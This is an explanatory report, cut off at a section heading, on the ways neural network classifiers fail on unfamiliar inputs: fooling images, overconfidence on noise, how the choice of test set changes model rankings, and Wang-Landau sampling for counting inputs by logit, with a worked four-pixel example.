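# Can sampling the input space reveal how neural network classifiers fail in an open world?

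## What are the input space, the open world and a classifier failure?

A neural network classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Its designers write a function with many adjustable numbers rather than explicit rules, and a training procedure tunes those numbers on labelled examples until the function's outputs mostly match the labels. Hospitals, banks and car makers use such programs to read scans, flag fraud and recognise objects on the road. Before release, developers usually run the classifier on a test set, labelled examples held back from training. The test accuracy is the share of these examples that it classifies correctly.

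A test set holds thousands of inputs, sometimes millions. A neural network classifier returns an answer for every input of the right format, and almost none of those inputs resemble anything in the test set. Researchers have looked for failures that test sets miss, some by drawing inputs at random and some by searching for inputs that cause failures. Their findings depend heavily on what they count as an input and as a failure.

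### From pixels to a label

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, trained small networks to tell a handwritten 0 from a handwritten 1. The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals. An image enters such a network as a list $x$ of pixel values, and the network computes from it a single number $z$, the logit. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describes logits as the numbers that go into the function that produces probabilities. With two classes, that function is the sigmoid:

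$$P(\text{the image is a 1}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The prediction is more confident the further the logit is from 0. A logit of 0 gives each digit a probability of 50%. A logit of 5 gives the 1 a probability of 99.3%, and a logit of −5 gives the 0 that same probability.

Classifiers with more than two classes compute one logit per class and pass them through the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, so the outputs always add up to one. As *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) points out, this means there is no "none of the above" option, and even a very anomalous input is assigned to some class, possibly with very high confidence. The sigmoid has the same property, so the digit network will classify a photograph of a shoe, shrunk to the right size and turned grey, as a 0 or a 1.

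Most strange inputs do not land near a logit of zero, where the output would be uncertain. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, found that only a small fraction of images from unknown classes received low probabilities for every known class.

### How many inputs there are

The input space is the set of all inputs a model can accept. For images, its size is the number of values one pixel can have, raised to the power of the number of pixels.

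Liu and colleagues built a toy input space small enough to list in full. They cropped the MNIST digits, shrank them to 5 by 5 pixels and made each pixel black or white, depending on whether it fell below the average brightness. Twenty-five pixels with two values each allow $2^{25}$ = 33,554,432 images, and a computer can run a small network on every one.

A full MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with 256 possible shades of grey, so there are $256^{784}$ possible images, or about $10^{1888}$. Images in CIFAR-10, a common collection of small colour photographs, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. That makes 3,072 values per image and $256^{3072}$ possible images, or about $10^{7398}$. Even much faster hardware could not check them all. A machine that had checked a billion billion images every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than $10^{36}$.

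Nearly all of these images look like television static. Drawing pixel values at random shows this, and *Denoising Autoencoders for Overgeneralization in Neural Networks* (2017) describes the chance of producing a recognizable picture that way as negligible. The number of recognizable images can still be enormous. If only one MNIST-sized image in $10^{1000}$ showed something recognizable, there would still be about $10^{888}$ of them, far too many to list even though random sampling would almost never find one.

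### Closed world and open world

Test accuracy is a good guide to later performance under the closed-world assumption. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines this as the assumption that test data are drawn independently from the same distribution as the training data. *Open-world Machine Learning* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses a class-based definition, in which the labels that occur in testing are exactly those that occurred in training. CIFAR-10 satisfies the class-based definition, as *Open Horizons* (2025) notes, because its ten classes, from airplane to truck, never change.

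In an open world, inputs may come from classes or sources absent from training. Zhu and colleagues give the examples of a self-driving car that meets a deer or a hole in the road, neither of which was among its training classes, and a lung-disease model whose training data predate COVID-19. Developers can add an "other" class and fill it with assorted images, but Bendale and Boult observe that nobody can train on all possible examples of the unknown.

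Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution than the training data. Yang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift. In semantic shift, the input belongs to a new class, as when someone gives the 0/1 network a handwritten 7. In covariate shift, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes, as when the 1 comes from a photograph of a chalkboard.

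Papers disagree on what counts as OOD. *Better the Devil you Know* (2019) follows a narrow usage, in which OOD inputs must also have labels that never occur in the training data, so the chalk 1 would not qualify. Valdenegro-Toro would count it, just as he counts a dog of a breed missing from a training set of dogs. The wider usage fits this report's question better, since a classifier can fail on inputs with new or familiar labels. Under both usages, OOD inputs belong to the input space. The 7, the chalk 1 and the static all fit in 784 grey pixels, and the network returns a logit for each.

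### Three kinds of failure

To call a classifier's output wrong, we need something to compare it with. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses a labelling oracle $\mathcal{O}$, which maps every possible input to its true label, or to a "garbage class" $\bot$ if it has none. In practice, the oracle is a group of people looking at pictures. If $f(x)$ is the classifier's label for an input $x$, we can distinguish three kinds of failure by comparing $f(x)$ with $\mathcal{O}(x)$.

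**A wrong label on a valid input.** For example, people agree that an image shows a 1, but the network labels it 0. In symbols, $\mathcal{O}(x)$ is one of the known classes and $f(x) \neq \mathcal{O}(x)$. Test sets measure this failure on the inputs they contain. Most adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to cause an error, are also failures of this kind.

One kind of failure is **a confident label on an input that belongs to none of the known classes**. The input may be visual noise or a real object of an unknown class. Bendale and Boult show a network trained on everyday photographs that labeled a picture of rocks "baseball" and a fish of an unknown kind "hammerhead shark". Any label would be wrong for such inputs, so the failure is the high confidence. Low confidence would at least give the user, or a separate program that rejects unfamiliar inputs, a signal to act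 on.

A classifier can fail by **keeping the same label when the input's meaning has changed**. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) introduced this failure by changing the class-specific content of images without changing the network's internal activations. Tramèr and colleagues turned an MNIST 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels, and networks that were too insensitive to such changes still labelled it a 3. Formally, $\mathcal{O}(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x)$, yet $f(x^*) = f(x)$.

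Taken alone, the altered image is just a valid input with a wrong label. The failure deserves its own name because the usual robustness test misses it. That test makes small changes to an image and looks for outputs that change when they should stay the same, so a network will pass even if its output should have changed but didn't.

None of these failures shows up in the network's numbers alone. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a classifier that outputs "dog" for every input, which makes it perfectly stable but useless.

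Tramèr and colleagues prove that a formula, such as a rule that images a small pixel distance apart mean the same thing, cannot in general replace the human judges. Suppose a distance measure always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Giving each new image the label of its nearest labelled neighbour would then be a perfect classifier, so building the distance measure is as hard as solving the original task. People have to do the labelling, which is slow, and they do not always agree. In their experiments, Tramèr and colleagues counted a digit's meaning as changed only when about 70% of the human labellers chose the same new label.

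### Three ways to weigh the inputs

No classifier is right on every possible input, so an overall verdict depends on how much each failure counts. One formula covers the averages:

$$\text{failure rate} = \sum_{x} w(x)\,\text{fail}(x)$$

Here $\text{fail}(x)$ is 1 if the classifier fails on $x$ and 0 otherwise. The weights $w(x)$ add up to one, and the result depends heavily on how they are chosen.

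The uniform measure gives every possible input the same weight. In a second paper, *Evaluation of human-model prediction difference on the Internet Scale of Data*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) defend it with equal a priori probabilities, the principle of treating all inputs alike when we have no prior knowledge of what will arrive. This is a clear rule for counting inputs but a poor forecast of them, because people who deploy a digit reader know that its inputs will not be mostly static. The measure also depends on the image format, since doubling the resolution changes the share of the space that the same scene occupies.

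The operational distribution weights each input by its chance of being the next one the deployed model receives. Software engineers have long called this an "operational profile", and Dong and colleagues apply the idea to classifiers. With these weights, the formula gives what they call the probability of misclassification per random input. This is the share of inputs that the model would misclassify over long-run use, which is usually what people want to know. The distribution is unknown, so engineers must estimate it from data collected in use or in advance, and such data can miss inputs like the deer on the road.

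Worst-case weighting drops the average and looks only at the worst input, so a single failure anywhere counts as failure. Researchers often soften this by mixing it with an average. The standard robust error, as Tramèr and colleagues define it, draws images from the data distribution and then asks of each one whether any small change can produce a wrong label:

$$\text{robust error} = \sum_{x} p(x)\,\max_{\text{size}(d)\,\le\,\varepsilon} \text{wrong}(x, d)$$

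Here $p(x)$ is the chance of drawing the image $x$ from the data distribution. The maximum is taken at the most damaging change $d$ of size at most $\varepsilon$, and $\text{wrong}(x, d)$ is 1 when the classifier's label for the changed image differs from the correct label of $x$, and 0 otherwise.

The 5-by-5 network shows how much the verdicts can differ. Its test accuracy is 99.7%, so if users give it only shrunken MNIST digits, its operational failure rate is about 0.3% and it looks excellent. But Liu and colleagues also ran it on all 34 million possible grids, and most produced a logit of around −5, which the sigmoid turns into 99.3% confidence in a 0. A random scatter of black and white squares is seldom a 0, so the network looks bad under the uniform measure. How bad is unclear, because nobody has labelled all 34 million grids and quite a few blobs could pass for a 0 at this resolution.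 The 0.3% of test images that the network misclassifies are enough to show that it fails in the worst case.

### Sampling, search and proof

One can check every input in a space of 34 million, but in a space of $10^{1888}$ one has to examine a small part or reason about the space without checking each input.

Sampling draws inputs according to a stated weighting, or according to a different one with a known correction. The share of failures in the sample, after any correction, estimates the share in the whole input space under the stated weighting. This estimate has a margin of error, and the sample may miss rare failures altogether.

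Search, which engineers also call falsification, ignores the stated weighting and looks for inputs that cause failures, often by repeatedly changing an input in whatever way makes the output worse. One success proves that a failure exists, but the number of successes is weak evidence of how common failures are, because it depends on the effort and skill put into the search as much as on the quality of the model. *Where World Models Break* (2026) searches for valid inputs on which world models, networks that predict what will happen next in an environment, go wrong. In one case, changing only the starting position raised the average error in a predicted position from 13.2 to 89.0 pixels. The paper states that its collections of failures do not estimate how common failures would be in deployment.

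Textbooks do not always separate finding a failure from estimating how common failures are. *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, groups falsification and failure probability estimation together as sampling-based methods, apart from formal ones. The grouping makes sense for classifying algorithms, since both kinds run the system on chosen inputs and observe the result. For someone reading the results, it matters more whether a method found a failure or estimated the share of inputs that fail.

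Proof, or formal verification, uses mathematical reasoning to establish that no input in a given region causes a failure. Dong and colleagues describe the classic form, in which a solver takes the network and a region around one image as a logic problem and answers yes or no. The answer covers every point in the region, including those that no sample would reach. They note that such solvers work poorly with large networks and high-dimensional inputs, and that a "no" does not show whether the region contains one failure or is full of them.

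A proof also covers only the property that someone specified. Tramèr and colleagues took an MNIST network that was certified to keep its correct label on 87% of the test images under any change of up to 0.4 in each pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. They then turned digits into other digits with changes within that limit. On the images they altered by hand, the network agreed with human labellers 12% of the time. The certificate was mathematically sound, but it rested on the assumption that a change of that size never alters what the digit is.

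## Why can a classifier with high test accuracy still fail on unfamiliar inputs?

Training adjusts the numbers inside a network so as to lower its average loss, a measure of error, on the training examples. For classifiers, the usual loss is the cross-entropy:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the $N$ training images, $y_i$ is its correct label, and $P(y_i\mid x_i)$ is the probability that the network assigns to that label. The loss depends only on the network's outputs on the training images, so two networks that agree on those images have the same loss even if they disagree on every other image in the input space. A network's outputs on other images depend on its design and the details of the training procedure. These usually lead to correct outputs on images that resemble the training data, so test accuracy can be very high. But MNIST's 60,000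 training images cover almost none of the input space.

More data of the same kind would not fully solve this, because a classifier learns which class is more likely for a given image, and not how likely the image itself is. Suppose zeros and ones are equally common, and write $p(x\mid 1)$ for the chance that someone writing a 1 produces exactly the image $x$. Bayes' rule then gives the correct probability of a 1:

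$$P(1\mid x) = \frac{p(x\mid 1)}{p(x\mid 1)+p(x\mid 0)}$$

A patch of static might have a chance of $10^{-3000}$ of coming from someone writing a 1 and $10^{-3010}$ of coming from someone writing a 0. Nobody would ever produce it by writing either digit, but the ratio is ten billion to one, so even a classifier that had learned the exact probabilities would call it a 1 with near certainty. The formula leaves out $p(x)$, the overall chance of meeting this image. *OMNIINPUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which proposes a way to evaluate classifiers over the whole input space, concludes that a classifier would also have to learn $p(x)$ to cope with an open world.

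### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that a network would assign to a given class with high confidence. They had hoped the images would be recognizable. They tested LeNet, a small digit network with a test error of 0.94%, and AlexNet, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. AlexNet's error was 42.6%, close to the best available when the network was new.

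Their main tool was an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the best image found so far for each class. At every step, it picks one of these images at random, changes it randomly and runs the result through the network. If the network gives the changed image a higher confidence for any class than it gave that class's current best image, the changed image replaces the current best.

In one version, the algorithm started from noise and changed pixels independently. Within 50 generations, it found images that looked like static but that LeNet classified as each digit with at least 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool this way. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was only 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image with at least 99% confidence.

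In another version, a small evolving formula computed each pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetrical and repeating patterns. AlexNet's median confidence then reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about as high as for natural photographs. People would not have guessed the classes from these pictures, but many contained features of the predicted object. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Orange on blue may be enough to separate starfish from the other 999 classes, and a network can lower its training loss by learning those colours without learning that a starfish has five arms.

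Nguyen and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by retraining the networks with an extra class for fooling images. For the digits, they evolved images and retrained 15 times, until fooling images made up a quarter of the training set. Evolution still produced new fooling images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, one round of retraining cut the median confidence for evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network had learned, at least in part, to detect the generator's style. People had bred 70 recognizable pictures with the same kind of formula, and the network put 45 of them in the fooling class.

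Since all these images came from a search, they do not tell us how common such confident nonsense is.

### Confidence on noise

A classifier can be highly confident on random noise, which requires no search to find. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a three-layer MNIST classifier to a test error of 1.69% and gave it images of noise. Its average confidence was 91% on Gaussian noise, whose pixel values follow a bell curve, and 83% on uniform noise, in which every shade is equally likely. Uniform noise samples the input space under the uniform measure, so 83% is a rough estimate of this network's average confidence over the whole space. The network was even more confident on letters in printed typefaces, averaging 92%.

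In the same experiments, though, the network was usually more confident on real digits than on unfamiliar images. When a randomly chosen test digit was compared with a randomly chosen unfamiliar image, the digit got the higher confidence about 90% of the time for Gaussian noise, 99% for uniform noise and 85% for printed letters. So this network's confidence was a poor probability estimate but a fairly good way to rank inputs from familiar to unfamiliar.

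Networks also differ a lot in their confidence on noise. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) reports an average confidence on smoothed noise of 46% for a network trained on MNIST and 82.5% for one trained on CIFAR-10.

### Why confidence can grow far from the data

Hein and colleagues also proved that, in a large family of networks, confidence approaches 100% as one moves away from the data in almost any direction. These networks use the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. The other steps are linear or, like the ReLU, made of linear pieces. Such a network therefore cuts the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region the logit of class $k$ follows a fixed formula

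$$f_k(x) = v_k\cdot x + a_k$$

where $v_k$ is a list of weights, one per pixel, and $a_k$ is a constant.

The proof starts from an image $x$ and multiplies all its pixel values by a growing number $\alpha$, which moves the input outward along a ray. The regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it, so the ray cannot leave a region and return. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

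From then on, the logit of each class is $\alpha(v_k\cdot x)+a_k$. Let $k^*$ be the class with the largest $v_k\cdot x$. Its lead over every other class grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and the softmax turns this lead into a probability:

$$P(k^*\mid\alpha x)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\neq k^*}e^{-\alpha(v_{k^*}-v_k)\cdot x\,-\,(a_{k^*}-a_k)}}$$

Every exponential in the sum shrinks towards zero as $\alpha$ grows, so the probability tends to 1. This assumes that no two classes have exactly the same weights in a region, which is a very mild condition. The result also fails in the rare directions where two classes tie for the largest $v_k\cdot x$.

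The theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum and the ray soon leaves the input space. Hein and colleagues note this limit and tested how much it matters. They scaled up uniform noise images until the network was 99.9% confident, then lowered every pixel value above the maximum to the maximum. Ordinary networks trained on four datasets were still more than 95% confident on 98.7% to 99.9% of these images.

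This shows that the input space contains many confident errors of this sort, but the images are far from typical. For the CIFAR-10 network, the median multiplier was 8.1. Multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 pushes about 88% of the values over the maximum, which makes a mostly white image with scattered darker specks. Uniform sampling would almost never produce such an image. The MNIST network needed a multiplier of only 1.5, which pushes a third of the pixels over the maximum.

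Hein and colleagues lowered confidence on unfamiliar inputs by adding noise images to the training data and penalizing confident answers to them. They also altered these images to make them as misleading as possible. The MNIST network's confidence on smoothed noise fell from 46% to 10%, the minimum with ten classes, while its test error rose only from 0.51% to 0.66%. Its average confidence on pictures of clothing fell from 65% to 24%, but on EMNIST, whose handwritten characters look much more like the training digits, it fell only from 82% to 75%.

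### Why confidence often falls instead

Other kinds of unfamiliar input make networks less confident. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained image and text networks on eight datasets and tested them on shifted versions, such as blurred photographs, sketches of familiar objects and reviews by new customers. They scored how unfamiliar each shifted dataset was by training a small model to tell it apart from the training data. On average, the network's outputs came closer to a constant as the datasets became more unfamiliar.

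This constant is roughly the best answer the network could give if it had to ignore its input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, that answer is the class frequencies in the training data, which are 10% for each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. As the network's output approaches this answer, its predictions become less confident.

Kang and colleagues traced the drift to how each layer multiplies its incoming signal by weights and adds constants, called biases. After training, the weights respond mainly to a few directions, which the signals from training images tend to follow. Signals from unfamiliar images only partly align with these directions, so they get weaker with each layer. Near the end of the network the biases dominate, and together they produce an output close to the class frequencies.

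This is compatible with the ReLU theorem. Brightening an image without limit makes the first term of $v_k\cdot x+a_k$ dominate the constant, so confidence rises. Blur and changes of style tend to weaken the part of the output that depends on the image, so the constant dominates and confidence falls. A network's confidence on an unfamiliar input therefore depends on the way the input differs from the training data as well as on its distance from that data.

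This drift toward the constant has exceptions. Adversarial digits produced stronger signals than ordinary digits and moved the outputs further from the constant, perhaps because searching for an input that causes an error aligns the signal with the weights. The same mechanism could explain the fooling images. When Kang and colleagues added specks of noise to photographs of faces, the outputs of a network that estimates age also moved away from the constant. The network predicted higher ages, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

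The 5-by-5 digit network from the previous section does not fit the pattern either. Its training data contained similar numbers of zeros and ones, so the constant would be a logit close to 0, but most possible inputs gave a logit of around −5. But Kang and colleagues limit their claim to inputs with many dimensions, and this network's inputs have only 25 pixels.

Even where the drift occurs, a standard classifier still names a class. Kang and colleagues therefore trained another CIFAR-10 network to predict rewards: +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If this network ignores its input, its best estimate for naming any class is

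$$0.1\times 1 + 0.9\times(-4) = -3.5$$

which is worse than the 0 for abstaining. As they added more noise to the images, the network abstained more often. The standard classifier, which had no such option in training, almost never did. This suggests that designers can partly choose what a network falls back on when its input is unfamiliar.

### How the choice of test set changes the ranking

If networks respond differently to different kinds of unfamiliar input, their ranking on one test set may not hold on another. Liu and colleagues tested this with four networks that pick out handwritten 1s. They always used the 1s from the MNIST test set as positive examples and tried five sets of negatives.

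The four networks were:

- a convolutional network, which scans an image in small patches;
- a perceptron, a simpler design that connects every pixel to every unit of the next layer;
- a ResNet, a deeper convolutional design, trained on images with added noise;
- another ResNet, trained to generate 1s and never shown any other digit.

The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of accepted images that are positives, and recall is the share of positives that the network accepts. Moving the acceptance threshold traces the curve, and the area under it is 100% if every positive scores higher than every negative.

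| Network | MNIST 0s | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Japanese characters (Kuzushiji-MNIST) | Handwritten characters (EMNIST) | Digits (QMNIST) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.81 | 98.87 | 93.93 | 79.42 | 13.84 |
| Perceptron | 100.00 | 99.42 | 92.03 | 90.68 | 15.81 |
| ResNet trained with noise | 100.00 | 99.11 | 93.93 | 95.10 | 15.69 |
| ResNet trained to generate 1s | 99.99 | 100.00 | 99.99 | 99.87 | 16.49 |

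The perceptron ties for first against 0s and comes last against Japanese characters. The convolutional network ties for second on the Japanese characters and comes last on everything else. The ResNet trained to generate 1s is first against everything except 0s, where it is third, a hundredth of a point behind the leaders. So the ordinary test set barely separates the three best networks, while the EMNIST characters spread those three over nine points. Scores are comparable only within a column, because the area also depends on the ratio of positives to negatives, as Hendrycks and Gimpel explain.

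Wrong labels are a likelier explanation for the poor QMNIST results than a failure of all four networks. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, built QMNIST as a reconstruction of MNIST, with 60,000 test digits, the first 10,000 of which match the MNIST test images one by one. According to *Learning Consistent Deep Generative Models from Sparse Data via Prediction Constraints* (2020), about 11% of the MNIST test images are 1s. If QMNIST has the same share, about 6,600 of the 60,000 "negatives" are genuine 1s, and about 1,100 of those are near-copies of the positives. Liu and colleagues do not mention removing them.

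We can check this by working out how a perfect recognizer of 1s would score if nobody had removed them. It would accept about 7,700 images, of which only the 1,100 official positives would count as correct, so its precision would be 1,100/7,700, or 14.3%. The same reasoning gives expected values for two other measures that Liu and colleagues report:

| Measure | Perfect recognizer, with 1s among the negatives | Reported range for the four networks |
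|---|---|---|
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 14.3% | 13.8% to 16.5% |
| Chance that a random positive outscores a random negative | 94.5% | 92.5% to 94.9% |
| Negatives accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of positives | 10.5% | 10.6% to 21.1% |

The match is close, especially for the ResNet trained to generate 1s, which scored 94.9% and 10.6% on the last two measures. The QMNIST scores therefore probably penalize the networks for recognizing 1s correctly.

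The high scores on EMNIST are puzzling because the version that Liu and colleagues used contains digits as well as letters, as *Prune Responsibly* (2020) describes. EMNIST's files store the images transposed, so its 1s may have reached the networks as horizontal strokes, but this is a guess. With both columns left out, the perceptron still falls from joint first against 0s to last against Japanese characters.

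### Newer models

Most of this evidence comes from small or old networks. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, studied convolutional networks and a newer design, the vision transformer. They still describe "silent failures", or confident wrong predictions, as a significant vulnerability of neural networks. Scores based on the output probabilities caught mistakes best on familiar kinds of images. On less familiar images, scores based on the geometry of the internal signals did better for the convolutional networks.

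Ordinary test scores can also miss failures in general-purpose AI models, which answer questions about text and images in words. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of these models on 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts came in 136 families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. But they passed only 85.8% of the families on average when a pass required answering each of the four variants correctly four times, or 16 correct answers in all.

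Some of this drop occurs because 16 tries offer more chances to fail than one. But the failures are not evenly spread. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors were spread at random, it would pass about $0.978^{16}$, or 70%, of the families. It passed 92.4%, because its errors cluster on particular prompts that it gets wrong almost every time. Different models also often fail on the same prompt. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three variants together produced 11 wrong answers. People had checked that all four variants had the same logic and a clear answer.

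These results show that a model can fail reliably on one input and succeed on others that people consider equivalent. The percentages are not everyday failure rates, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had failed during development. The prompts are also ordinary pictures and puzzles, so they do not test how the models handle static or other unrecognizable inputs.

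The models gave most of their wrong answers without hedging, meaning without expressing doubt or offering alternatives. Kelly and colleagues used another AI model to check the wrong answers, and it found hedging in 39% of those from Anthropic's models, 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. They did not check the correct answers in the same way, so we do not know whether the models hedge more when they are wrong.

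## How can one count the inputs behind each output without listing them all?

Write $y(x)$ for the logit that a network computes from the input $x$, and $\Omega$ for the whole input space. The output distribution is the number of inputs that share each logit:

$$\rho(z)=\sum_{x\in\Omega}\delta\big(z-y(x)\big)$$

The symbol $\delta$ picks out the inputs whose logit is $z$. Logits can take any value on a continuous scale, so a program divides the scale into bins, for example one for all logits from 4 to 5, and counts the inputs in each bin. The counts are so large that programs store their natural logarithm, the log count:

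$$S(z)=\ln\rho(z)$$

Raising the log count $S$ by 1 multiplies the count by about 2.7. A bin that holds a single image has a log count of 0, and all $256^{784}$ MNIST-sized images together have a log count of 4,347, so the log count of every non-empty bin of an MNIST network lies between these two values.

Physicists have worked on the same counting problem for decades. A configuration is a complete description of a physical system, and each configuration has an energy. The density of states is the number of configurations at each energy, and its logarithm is the entropy. In the Ising model, a standard model of a magnet, a configuration is a grid of spins, each pointing up or down, and the energy is lower when more neighbours agree. Liu and colleagues noticed that a network with one output has the same structure, with the image as the configuration and the logit as the energy. A method that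 counts spin grids by energy can therefore also count images by logit.

### What uniform sampling can count

The simplest way to estimate $\rho(z)$ is to draw images uniformly at random, run the network on each and make a histogram of the logits. This works better than the size of the input space suggests. If a bin holds a share $p$ of all inputs, the estimate of $p$ from $n$ draws has a standard error of

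$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the size of the input space does not appear in the formula. With 10,000 draws, a bin that holds 10% of all images gets an estimate of 10% give or take 0.3 points, whether the images have 25 pixels or 25 million.

One can learn where most settings of a network's weights lie without visiting them all. Discussions of the problem sometimes obscure this by stressing how long it would take to visit every setting, as Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024) do in *Density of states in neural networks*, where they counted weight settings rather than inputs.

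Uniform sampling fails for rare outputs. A million draws will usually miss any bin that holds much less than a millionth of the inputs. Since $\ln 10^6$ is about 14, they reveal only the bins whose log count is within about 14 of the log of the total number of inputs. For MNIST-sized images, that log total is 4,347, and even $10^{36}$ draws would reveal only the bins within about 83 of it. If real digits get logits that almost no other image gets, uniform sampling will never find the other images that share those logits.

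### The Wang-Landau algorithm

In 2001, the physicists Wang and Landau published *An efficient, multiple range random walk algorithm to calculate the density of states*, which describes a way to reach rare energies and count the configurations at each one in the same run. Their method is a random walk that moves between configurations by small random changes and sometimes rejects a change.

Suppose we knew $\rho$ and gave every input $x$ the weight $1/\rho(y(x))$. A bin with $\rho(z)$ inputs would then have a total weight of $\rho(z)\times 1/\rho(z)=1$, so a walk that followed these weights would spend equal time in each bin, however few inputs the bin held. Since $\rho$ is unknown, the algorithm uses a running estimate $\tilde S$ of the log count and corrects it as the walk proceeds.

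At the start, $\tilde S$ is 0 in every bin, and so is a separate histogram $H$ that counts visits. The walk begins at some input $x$ with logit $z$, and an update $F$ starts at 1. Then:

1. Change $x$ at random to get a proposal $x'$, and run the network on it to get its logit $z'$.
2. Move to $x'$ with probability $\min\big(1,\,e^{\tilde S(z)-\tilde S(z')}\big)$. Otherwise stay at $x$.
3. In the bin of the current input, add $F$ to $\tilde S$ and 1 to $H$. Do this even if the walk did not move.
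4. Repeat until $H$ is flat. Wang and Landau count it as flat when every bin has at least 80% of the average number of visits.
5. Halve $F$, reset $H$ to zero, keep $\tilde S$, and return to the first step. Stop when $F$ is tiny.

Wang and Landau describe the update as multiplying the count by a factor that starts at $e$ and is repeatedly replaced by its square root. This is the same as adding $F$ to the logarithm of the count and halving $F$ each time the factor is reduced.

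The estimate corrects itself. If $\tilde S$ is too low in some bin, the walk accepts moves into that bin too readily and visits it too often, and each visit raises $\tilde S$ there. Large early updates build the rough shape quickly, and smaller ones then refine it. Wang and Landau stop when the update size $F$ falls to about $10^{-8}$, after 27 halvings. Starting with updates that small would be impractical, because it would take at least a hundred billion steps to build a difference of 1,000 between two log counts.

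The result is only relative, because adding the same constant to every bin would not change any acceptance probability. One known count fixes the constant. Wang and Landau used the fact that exactly two Ising configurations have the lowest energy, one with all spins up and one with all spins down. Mele and colleagues instead scale the counts so that they add up to the known total number of inputs, a method that also works for images.

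On a 32 by 32 Ising grid, whose exact counts are known, Wang and Landau's estimate of the log count was off by 0.035% on average. For a 256 by 256 grid, they split the energies into 15 overlapping ranges, ran a separate walk in each and joined the results. No exact count was available at that size, but the free energy computed from their estimated counts was within 0.0008% of the exact value.

### A worked example with four pixels

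In a small example, images have four pixels, each black (0) or white (1), and the "network" outputs the number of white pixels. There are 16 images, and the true counts for outputs 0 to 4 are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1.

With these counts as weights, the walk spends equal time in every bin. From the all-black image, any flip leads to an image with one white pixel, and the walk accepts it with probability 1/4. From an image with one white pixel, one flip in four leads back to all black, and the walk always accepts it. The chance of moving is 1/4 in both directions, so the walk visits the two bins equally often. The same holds for every other pair of neighbouring bins.

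Now suppose the counts are unknown. The table shows a walk that starts at 0110 with $F=1$. The random choices are made up, but the acceptance probabilities are calculated from the rule.

| Step | Proposed image | Its output | Chance of acceptance | Move? | $\tilde S$ for outputs 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1110 | 3 | 100% | yes | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 1111 | 4 | 100% | yes | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 |
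| 3 | 1011 | 3 | 100% | yes | 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 |
| 4 | 1010 | 2 | 100% | yes | 0, 0, 1, 2, 1 |
| 5 | 1110 | 3 | 37% | no | 0, 0, 2, 2, 1 |
| 6 | 0010 | 1 | 100% | yes | 0, 1, 2, 2, 1 |
| 7 | 0000 | 0 | 100% | yes | 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 |
| 8 | 0100 | 1 | 100% | yes | 1, 2, 2, 2, 1 |
| 9 | 1100 | 2 | 100% | yes | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 |

At step 5, the current image has output 2, where $\tilde S$ is 1, and the proposed image has output 3, where $\tilde S$ is 2. The chance of acceptance is therefore $e^{1-2}$, or 37%. In this run the walk stays at the current image, and the bin for output 2 gets the update.

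After nine steps, the estimated counts are proportional to $e^1, e^2, e^3, e^2$ and $e^1$. Scaled to add up to 16, they are 1.1, 2.9, 8.0, 2.9 and 1.1, which is already close to the true counts, partly by luck. The run is far from finished. The bins average 1.8 visits, so each needs at least 1.44 for the histogram to be flat, and two bins have only one. The walk would continue with $F=1$ until the histogram was flat, then with $F=1/2$, and so on.

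### Why random pixel changes stall

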